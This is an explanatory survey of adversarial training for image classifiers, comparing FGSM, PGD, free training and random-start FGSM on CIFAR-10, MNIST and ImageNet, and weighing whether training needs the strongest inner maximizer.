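# Whether adversarial training needs the strongest inner maximizer

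## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. The trainer alters each training image, within a fixed limit, so that the model does as badly on it as possible, and then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. The search for the damaging alteration takes most of the computing time, and researchers disagree about how thorough it has to be.

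### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's prediction error, and the same altered image could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In a much-copied demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each input value of an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, then a strong classifier, classified the photograph differently.

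Studying the problem requires defining a small change. The usual definition caps how far any single pixel value may move, and this cap is called the perturbation budget, ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual budget for CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes) is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is often 0.3.

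A perturbation δ is within budget if ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ. The set of allowed perturbations is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, though it is shaped like a cube. At each corner, every pixel has moved by the full ε, up or down. This constraint is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but it is easy to compute with, and most research on adversarial training uses it.

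### The objective

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, θ, which training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y of an image x, and standard training lowers the average loss over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

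> minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The bracket is the inner maximization, the search for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on one image. The outer minimization then looks for weights that keep this worst loss low. The order matters because the attacker sees the weights before choosing a perturbation. If the true maximum loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. A small loss found by a search that stops short of the maximum does not give this guarantee.

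To lower the worst-case loss, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives a simple way to compute it: find the maximizing δ, then hold it fixed while taking the ordinary gradient at x + δ. One round of adversarial training is therefore an attack followed by a normal weight update on the attacked images. The theorem requires an exact maximum and a smooth loss, and neither condition holds for the usual networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but reported that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

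### Two attacks and what they cost

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss (a forward pass).
2. Work backwards to the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel (a backward pass).
3. Set δ = ε · sign(gradient), so that every pixel moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

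Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) spreads the climb over several smaller moves:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, with one forward and one backward pass.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Clip every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 until k steps are complete.

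Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an attack that takes seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The steps could cover 14/255 in total, so the attack can reach the boundary of the allowed region and still have steps left to adjust the perturbation along it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and reports that the iterated version gives better results.

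A standard weight update takes one forward and one backward pass. FGSM adds one more pair, so an epoch (one sweep through the data) takes about as much compute as two standard epochs (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast Is Better Than Free*). PGD-k adds k pairs, for k + 1 in all. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this as a minimum, since adversarial training may also need more epochs. Adversarial training does not increase the compute needed to run the finished model.

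Measured training times are somewhat lower than the k + 1 rule predicts. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 780 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9 where the rule gives 8. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long as standard training where the rule gives 3. One likely reason is that a weight update needs gradients for the weights as well as for the signals flowing through the network, while an attack step can skip the weight gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts the arithmetic in a standard update as equal to three forward passes, and in ten PGD steps as equal to only about twenty. With TRADES, a training loss that compares the model's output on clean and attacked images, the full update takes about 27, or nine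 times the arithmetic of a standard update.

Multiplying the computation by seven or nine is inconvenient on CIFAR-10 and was close to prohibitive on ImageNet, which has more than a million larger images. Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs to train robust ImageNet models.

### When one step is exact

FGSM finds the worst case if the loss is linear in the input. Moving the input by δ changes a linear loss with gradient g by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and each term depends on only one pixel. The attacker can therefore maximize each term separately by choosing δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). This adds ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) to the loss, which is the largest increase possible within the ball.

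A logistic classifier, a simple model that outputs a probability, gives a numerical example. Take weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), an input with score w·x = 0.5, and the label +1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)) = 0.474. With a budget of ε = 0.1 per coordinate, the attacker lowers the score most by decreasing the first and third coordinates by 0.1 and increasing the second by 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to 0.15, and the loss rises to 0.621. The model still classifies the input correctly, but a budget above 0.5/3.5 ≈ 0.143 would flip the prediction.

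FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly in this example, even though the loss is not linear in the input. The loss depends on the input only through the score, which is linear, and the loss always falls as the score rises. The signs of the gradient are therefore the same everywhere in the ball, so PGD would reach the same corner with more computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the sum of absolute weights gains a term with every added input value while the budget stays fixed, so the same budget can shift the score more on larger images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and if the weights averaged only 0.01 in size, a budget of 8/255 could shift the score by almost a full point. In their test on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%.

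### Why deep networks allow only an approximate search

In a deep network, the input gradient may change between x and the corner of the ball that FGSM jumps to. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the ball. PGD copes with moderate curvature by recomputing the gradient after each small step, but it can still end at a local maximum when there is a higher one elsewhere in the ball.

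Exact search is impractical at training scale. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online tutorial behind Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness*, explains that an exact method would have to solve an integer program with as many variables as the network has hidden units, and repeat this for every image on every pass through the data. Practical training instead lowers the loss at the point the attack reaches, and the true maximum is at least that high.

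### The attack in training and the attack in evaluation

FGSM and PGD are used in both training and evaluation. Training runs the attack at every weight update, so each extra step adds computation throughout training. Evaluation runs it only on the finished model and a test set, so it can use many more steps, such as fifty from each of ten starting points. The result is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. This figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

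A network's measured accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD-7, had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. On their MNIST network, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

Testing a model only with the attack used to train it is even riskier, because a network can learn to resist that attack without resisting stronger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM examples, but this result doesn't show how the model would perform against stronger attacks. In an extreme case, one of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-trained networks reached 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. They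 usually test with PGD-50-10, which runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starts and counts an image as correctly classified only if all ten runs fail to cause a misclassification.

Even a long PGD run can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are uninformative. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was almost completely ineffective until they divided the network's output scores by a constant, which does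 not change its predictions.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm run on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the output scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

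An image counts as safe only if it survives all four attacks. On the overconfident model, the cross-entropy attack alone left 79.67% robust accuracy and the full ensemble left 40.22%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example. It has since become the usual test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defenses. A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack, because 50% under AutoAttack indicates a considerably more robust model than 50% under PGD-7.

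### The open question

Researchers agree that evaluation needs a strong attack, but they disagree about how well training must solve the inner maximization for the model to withstand one. They also disagree about whether solving it better always makes the model more robust. Each additional attack step in training brings the perturbation closer to the worst case specified by the objective, but requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues advise training against the strongest adversary available. Wong and colleagues report that a single step from a random starting point works as well as PGD with a fraction of the computation. Other researchers argue that the strongest perturbations damage training, or that the attack should start weak and grow stronger as the model improves.

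## The argument that the training attack must be strong

Mądry and colleagues give two instructions for robust training: use a network with enough parameters to fit a complicated boundary between classes (high capacity), and "use the strongest possible adversary". Earlier defences mostly targeted one known attack at a time, whereas the min-max guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the guarantee holds only for the true inner maximum, so the training attack should come as close to that maximum as possible.

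The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives the same advice, based on experience. It reports that the better the search solves the inner problem, the closer Danskin's theorem seems to come to holding, and concludes that the trainer should "incorporate a strong attack into the inner maximization procedure".

### Lowering a lower bound

Write A(θ, x) for the perturbation that a particular attack finds on image x. Since this perturbation lies inside the allowed ball, its loss can't exceed the largest loss in the ball:

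> L(θ, x + A(θ, x), y) ≤ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the loss on the perturbations the training attack finds, but an attacker's success depends on the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. The first loss is only a lower bound on the second, so if training reduces the first to 0.01, the second could be 0.01 or 10.

The tutorial chapter describes training on an upper bound on the maximum loss. In the simplest version, every pixel can range from x − ε to x + ε, and the trainer tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could then take. The worst loss consistent with those ranges is at least as high as any loss an attack can produce, so making it small guarantees that the true maximum is small too. But the chapter also reports that training on attacks gives better models in practice, both on clean images and under the best available attacks.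 Adversarial training therefore usually works with the lower bound that an attack provides, and succeeds only if that bound stays close to the true maximum.

The gap between the loss the attack finds and the true maximum is harmful because it isn't constant. If it were, any update that lowered one loss would lower the other by the same amount. But the attack takes its direction from the gradient of the network being trained, so a weight update can lower the measured loss either by making the network more resistant or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient no longer leads to a strong attack.

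Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, made this precise for single-step attacks. They argue that if the network is expressive enough, the single-step training objective has at least two very different global minima. The FGSM loss is close to zero at both, so the training loss alone can't distinguish them. The model is robust at one, where the true maximum is also close to zero, but at the other the true maximum is far higher. They call this second minimum degenerate because the model "learns to generate weak perturbations, rather than defend against strong ones". They compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its formal objective in a way its designer never intended.

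### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an input has a single pixel, the budget is ε = 1, and the loss at perturbation δ is 0.5 + 0.5·sin(3πδ/2).

| Search | Where it ends | Loss there |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean input) | δ = 0 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | δ = 1 | 0 |
| PGD from 0, step size 0.25 | alternates between δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.5 | 0.96 and 0.85 |
| Exact maximization | δ = 1/3 or δ = −1 | 1 |

The loss rises as δ increases from zero, so FGSM jumps to the right-hand edge of the ball. This takes it past the peak at 1/3 to the bottom of the next trough, where the loss is lower than on the clean input. PGD climbs to 0.25 and steps over the peak to 0.5, where the slope is reversed, so it steps back. Its loss never reaches exactly 1, but its best point is within 0.04 of that.

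Training can produce such a surface. If an adjustable weight w replaces 3π/2, the loss is 0.5 + 0.5·sin(wδ). Training starts at w = 2, where FGSM goes to δ = 1 and finds a loss of 0.95. Gradient descent on that loss increases w, and the FGSM loss falls to 0 as w approaches 3π/2 ≈ 4.71. The clean loss stays at 0.5 and the true maximum stays at 1 throughout, so the model gains no robustness. If the trainer had used the exact maximum at the nearest peak, the measured loss would have been 1 for every w in this range, its gradient with respect to w would have been zero, and w would have stayed at 2.

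A real network has thousands of pixels and millions of weights, so this example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

### What happened when researchers trained on FGSM

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on 50 machines and replaced half of each batch of 32 images with single-step adversarial examples. They chose a random perturbation budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed budget had resisted only attacks of that size.

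A network trained with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and a single step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern that the network can learn to recognize. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassified the corresponding example built without it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the label. It also disappeared when the attack took several steps, presumably because its output was then less predictable. They also found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in Goodfellow's earlier MNIST classifier, too few for anyone to have noticed beside the errors that the attack caused.

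The main experiments used a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. This attack doesn't use the true label, and training with it eliminated label leaking. The trained network reached 73.9% accuracy under this attack at 16/255, against 29.5% for an undefended network. Under the iterated version, its accuracy was only 7.5% at 4/255 and 1.5% at 16/255, against 5.5% and 0.7% for the undefended network. Under iterated FGSM at 16/255, it did slightly worse than the undefended network, at 23.2% against 25.9%. Label leaking therefore can't fully explain why single-step training is weak, since a network without it was still about as vulnerable to iterated attacks as one with no defence.

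On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained the same architecture in three ways and ran several attacks on each result. These are the accuracies of the smaller of their two networks:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

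After FGSM training, a network ten times wider showed the same pattern, with 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Both networks were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to label leaking, in which the network overfits to the restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. The third attack, which takes a small random step before FGSM, left accuracy almost unchanged, so testing with it would not have revealed the weakness to PGD.

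### Evidence that the gradients had stopped working

The low accuracy under PGD could mean that the network learned to resist FGSM's perturbations but not others, or that FGSM stopped producing damaging perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues tested for the second possibility on the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained.

The first test compared the losses reached by a single-step attack and an iterative attack on 1,000 test images. On a standard Inception v3, the single step achieved about 19% of the iterative attack's loss, and on the adversarially trained copy it achieved 7%. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger in the trained network, averaging 0.17 against 0.10, but the loss surface curved so sharply around each image that they no longer indicated where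 the loss was high. On two small MNIST networks with different architectures, FGSM's share of the achievable loss fell from 17% and 25% to 0%.

They also tested how perturbations transfer between networks. Single-step perturbations computed on the standard Inception v3 caused a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, an undefended network, while those computed on the adversarially trained copy caused 31.1%. Learning to resist FGSM would not by itself have made the copy's perturbations less harmful to other networks. The trained copy also had a higher error rate on perturbations computed on Inception v4 (36.3%) than on those computed from its own gradients (26.6%). An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a sign of gradient masking.

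If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that does this, R+FGSM, with a parameter α smaller than ε:

1. Move every pixel by α, up or down at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this new point.
3. Move every pixel by the remaining ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign.

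R+FGSM sets α to ε/2, so a pixel moves by the full budget if the random sign and the gradient sign agree, and returns to its original value if they disagree. In the sine example, R+FGSM starts at −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. From −0.5 it moves to −1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1, and from 0.5 it returns to 0, where the loss is 0.5. The average loss is 0.75, compared with 0 for plain FGSM.

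On the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding the random half-step to the least-likely-class attack raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so for this network a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. On a second network, Inception ResNet v2, the attack with two gradient steps was stronger, with an error rate of 41.6% against 37.5% for the attack with the random half-step.

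They also tried R+FGSM as a training attack. An MNIST network trained on it for 100 epochs reached more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under PGD-20. This was the main evidence before 2019 that adding a random step could not fix single-step training, but it comes from one network on one dataset, with half of the perturbation budget used for the random step.

### Why PGD is supposed to be strong enough

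PGD also gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss, so the case against FGSM applies to it as well unless its bound is tight. To gather evidence on this, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

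Madry et al. conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. Croce and Hein later found that PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss failed almost completely on an overconfident model, which shows that the conjecture does not hold for every network when PGD uses that loss.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports a smaller check on a network trained with PGD on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. The error was 2.8% under the 20-step attack used in training, 2.6% under FGSM, 2.9% under PGD with 40 steps and 2.8% when those 40 steps began from a random point. A standard network had an error of 71% under the training attack. The loss surface around one test image was also nearly flat, both along the gradient and in a random direction. We would expect this kind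 of agreement if the bound were tight, but all of these attacks follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. The chapter also advises starting PGD from random points during training. Without random starts, the loss surface can become shallow exactly at the training images and steep right beside them, so using several steps does not fully protect against the problem that affects FGSM.

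### What would count against the argument

No experiment can overturn the inequality, but it shows only that training on a weak attack might fail. The claim that the attack must be strong also assumes that training does drift towards the degenerate minimum, which is an empirical question. A single-step method would refute the claim at the budget tested if its models reliably withstood both long PGD runs with many restarts and attacks that use no gradients. The random-start method of Wong and colleagues is one candidate.

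Some early evidence pointed to exceptions. Mądry and colleagues accepted that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable training attack there. Tramèr and colleagues found that randomly blanking some input pixels during training kept one of their MNIST architectures from masking its gradients. After FGSM training with blanking, the network's error was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% under R+FGSM. Without blanking, it was 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM. The benefit was marginal in their other three architectures, and they did not use blanking on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there.

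The diagnosis also allows a remedy other than a stronger attack, which is to compute the perturbations on a network whose weights are not changing. This is the ensemble adversarial training of the paper's title. Each batch takes its perturbations either from the model in training or from one of several fixed, pre-trained networks, which the model cannot influence. With three such networks, the single-step attack again reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, almost the figure for an undefended network. The worst error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But iterative attacks with full access to the model succeeded about as often as before, so removing the gradient masking did not by itself make the network robust.

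The stronger advice, to use the strongest adversary possible, would lose support if adding attack steps during training stopped improving robustness. Mądry and colleagues did not follow it strictly. They trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, although PGD-20 still found more errors in the finished networks. They considered several starts per batch unnecessary because each image gets a new random start every time it is reused in training.

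Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterative examples. Despite the extra computation, their network gained no robustness and lost significant clean accuracy. They suspected that it was too small. Mądry and colleagues later saw small networks fail in a similar way. Under PGD training, these networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same architectures could classify accurately when trained on clean images.

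## The argument that one gradient step is enough

The argument for a single gradient step grew out of attempts to speed up adversarial training. PGD-7 needs eight forward and backward passes for every weight update. In 2019 two groups used the same passes to compute both perturbations and weight updates, and their networks resisted PGD about as well as Mądry's had. Wong and colleagues then studied why these faster methods worked and concluded that a single FGSM step is enough if it starts from a random point in the ball.

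### Free adversarial training

A single backward pass can yield the gradient for every weight and the gradient for every pixel, but PGD training uses only the pixel gradients during the attack and only the weight gradients during the update. Shafahi and colleagues use both from every pass. Their method, free adversarial training, works like this:

1. Take a batch of images and the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch (zero at the very start).
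2. Run x + δ through the network, forward and backward, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Add ε · sign(pixel gradient) to δ and clip it back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch until it has had m rounds, then move on to the next batch.

The trainer divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of passes equal to that of standard training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs, and the trainer updates the weights eight times on each batch in every epoch.

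Free training replays each batch because one backward pass supplies only one attack step. With m = 8, the first weight update on a batch uses perturbations built for different images, the second uses perturbations that have had one step on the current images, and the eighth uses perturbations that have had seven. Free training is therefore closer to PGD-7 than to single-step training. It differs from PGD-7 in that each step is as large as the whole perturbation budget. The weights also change between steps, so every perturbation is slightly out of date when the network trains on it.

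The out-of-date perturbations still work. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) suggests this is because perturbations often transfer between networks, and a network is very similar before and after an update. The paper's method goes further and reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next.

Replaying a batch eight times in a row could also make the network overfit those images or forget what it learned from earlier batches. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replaying batches in standard training, with no attack. Clean accuracy fell only slightly for small m, and even at m = 16 it stayed above that of PGD-7 models, which was 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100.

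Their main CIFAR-10 results, for a wide 32-layer residual network at a budget of 8/255, were as follows:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 45.94% | 785 |
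| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With eight replays (m = 8), free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD-7 and matched the robustness of the PGD-7 model that Mądry's group had published, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Results varied by only about 0.2 points across five runs. On CIFAR-100, where Shafahi and colleagues trained their own PGD-7 baseline, free training had higher clean accuracy (62.13% against 59.87%) and higher accuracy under PGD-20 (25.88% against 22.76%). They also plotted the loss around a few test images. The surface was about as smooth as the PGD-7 model's and rose most steeply in the direction of the attack, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

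On ImageNet at 2/255, a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image classifier) trained with four replays kept 43.39% accuracy under PGD-50. Training took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four GPUs. More replays did not help; with eight, accuracy was 40.01%. At 4/255, free training reached 60.21% clean accuracy and 31.88% under PGD-50. Training with PGD-2 took 3.46 times as long but reached 64.13% and 36.35%.

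Shafahi and colleagues called this gap slight and showed that free training could nearly close it with a larger network. A ResNet-152 trained this way reached 36.04% accuracy under PGD-50. They estimated that it takes 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, which is still less time than PGD-2 training takes on the smaller network. However, the larger network needs more computation each time it is used.

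Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, reduced the number of full passes in a different way. A change to the pixels affects the loss only through the first layer's output. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is therefore the product of the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which requires a full pass, and the derivative of the first layer, which takes little compute. Their method, YOPO-m-n, computes the first factor once, holds it fixed for n attack steps that use only the first layer, and repeats this m times. It then updates the weights with the sum of the weight gradients from all m full passes. YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with only five full passes. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, it reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes of training, against 47.04% in 2,713 minutes for PGD-10 training and 47.00% in 667 minutes for free training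 with eight replays. Zhang and colleagues describe free training as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO-m-1 updates the weights only at the end of the batch. Shafahi and colleagues later trained the same wide network with the same batch size and ten replays, and got 48.03%.

Free training is still used. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains all its robust models this way, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with m = 8.

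### FGSM from a random start

Wong and colleagues began with a puzzle. Free training takes steps of the full size ε, just as FGSM does, and yet its networks withstand PGD while FGSM-trained networks do not. One difference is the starting point. FGSM starts from the clean image, and free training starts from whatever perturbation the last batch left behind. There is little reason to think that a perturbation built for a truck is a good starting point for a frog, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from not starting at zero. That led them to a method without replays:

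1. For each pixel, draw a starting value of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, with α = 1.25ε.
4. Clip δ back into the budget and update the weights on x + δ.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random step before FGSM, and their MNIST network had failed under PGD-20. Wong and colleagues pointed to two differences: their random start can land anywhere in the ball, and their gradient step covers at least the full budget, whereas R+FGSM spends half the budget on each. They tested all four combinations on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten random seeds each:

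| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 (Tramèr) | ε/2 (Tramèr) | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform in the ball | ε/2 | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform in the ball | ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

Most of the difference came from the uniform start. The standard deviation of 36 points in the first row means that some runs produced fairly robust networks and others produced networks with almost no robustness. Tramèr's one network reached 18.0%, well within that range, so it was weak evidence against random starts in general.

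### The CIFAR-10 results

In the central experiment, Wong and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time at a budget of 8/255. They used a PreAct ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one Mądry's group and Shafahi's group had used. They averaged three runs of each variant and tested with PGD-50-10.

To speed up training, they borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly. One is a cyclic learning rate, which steadily increases the size of the weight updates to a peak and then lowers it to zero. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers.

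| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's δ | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Free, m = 8, same speed-ups | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
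| PGD-7, same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%. Accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 but fell to zero above 11/255. A step of 16/255, twice the budget, moves every pixel to the edge of the ball wherever it started, and it did no better than plain FGSM.

Some of the failed runs had been fairly robust for a while before they collapsed. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a 5-step PGD attack on a single training batch at the end of each epoch, and stopped training as soon as accuracy under the attack dropped. With early stopping, the zero-start network reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%.

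Their abstract describes the method as "as effective as PGD-based training". The results support this when compared with earlier publications. Mądry's published model had 45.80% robust accuracy, and free training had 46.33% in Shafahi's paper. But both figures come from a different, wider network and from weaker attacks than PGD-50-10. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison because it uses the same network, speed-ups and test. In that row, PGD-7 was 4.6 points more robust than the best single-step variant, but it took 68.8 minutes instead of 12.2 and its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

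In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) also found a clear gap between random-start FGSM and PGD training on the same ResNet-18 once PGD training had a good learning-rate schedule and stopped at the right time. The claim that random-start FGSM is "as effective as PGD" was true of PGD training as it was done in 2017.

### How much of the speed comes from using one step

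Wong and colleagues also tested how quickly each method could reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the same speed-ups for all. They tuned the peak learning rate for each method and looked for the fewest epochs needed to reach that accuracy.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| Random-start FGSM | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

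An epoch of random-start FGSM takes about a quarter as long as an epoch of PGD-7, but FGSM needs 1.5 times as many epochs, so PGD-7 takes 2.8 times as long overall. Free training has the shortest epochs but loses that advantage by needing 80 of them, largely because the cyclic schedule helps it less than it helps the other methods.

The paper mainly compares its 6 minutes of training with the roughly 80 hours of Mądry's original training. Wong and colleagues took 4,966 minutes (about 83 hours) to run the original PGD-7 code on the same hardware, so most of the time saving came from the smaller network and the faster training recipe, which PGD can also use.

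The choice of 45% as the target also matters. Random-start FGSM levelled off at about 46% in the main experiment, so 45% is close to the most it can do, while PGD-7 reaches 45% in a quarter of the epochs it used to reach 50.69%. Only PGD-7 would have met a 50% target in the main experiment.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared their method only with free training, using the same ResNet-50 architecture and PGD-50-10:

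| Budget | Method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Random-start FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4/255 | Random-start FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

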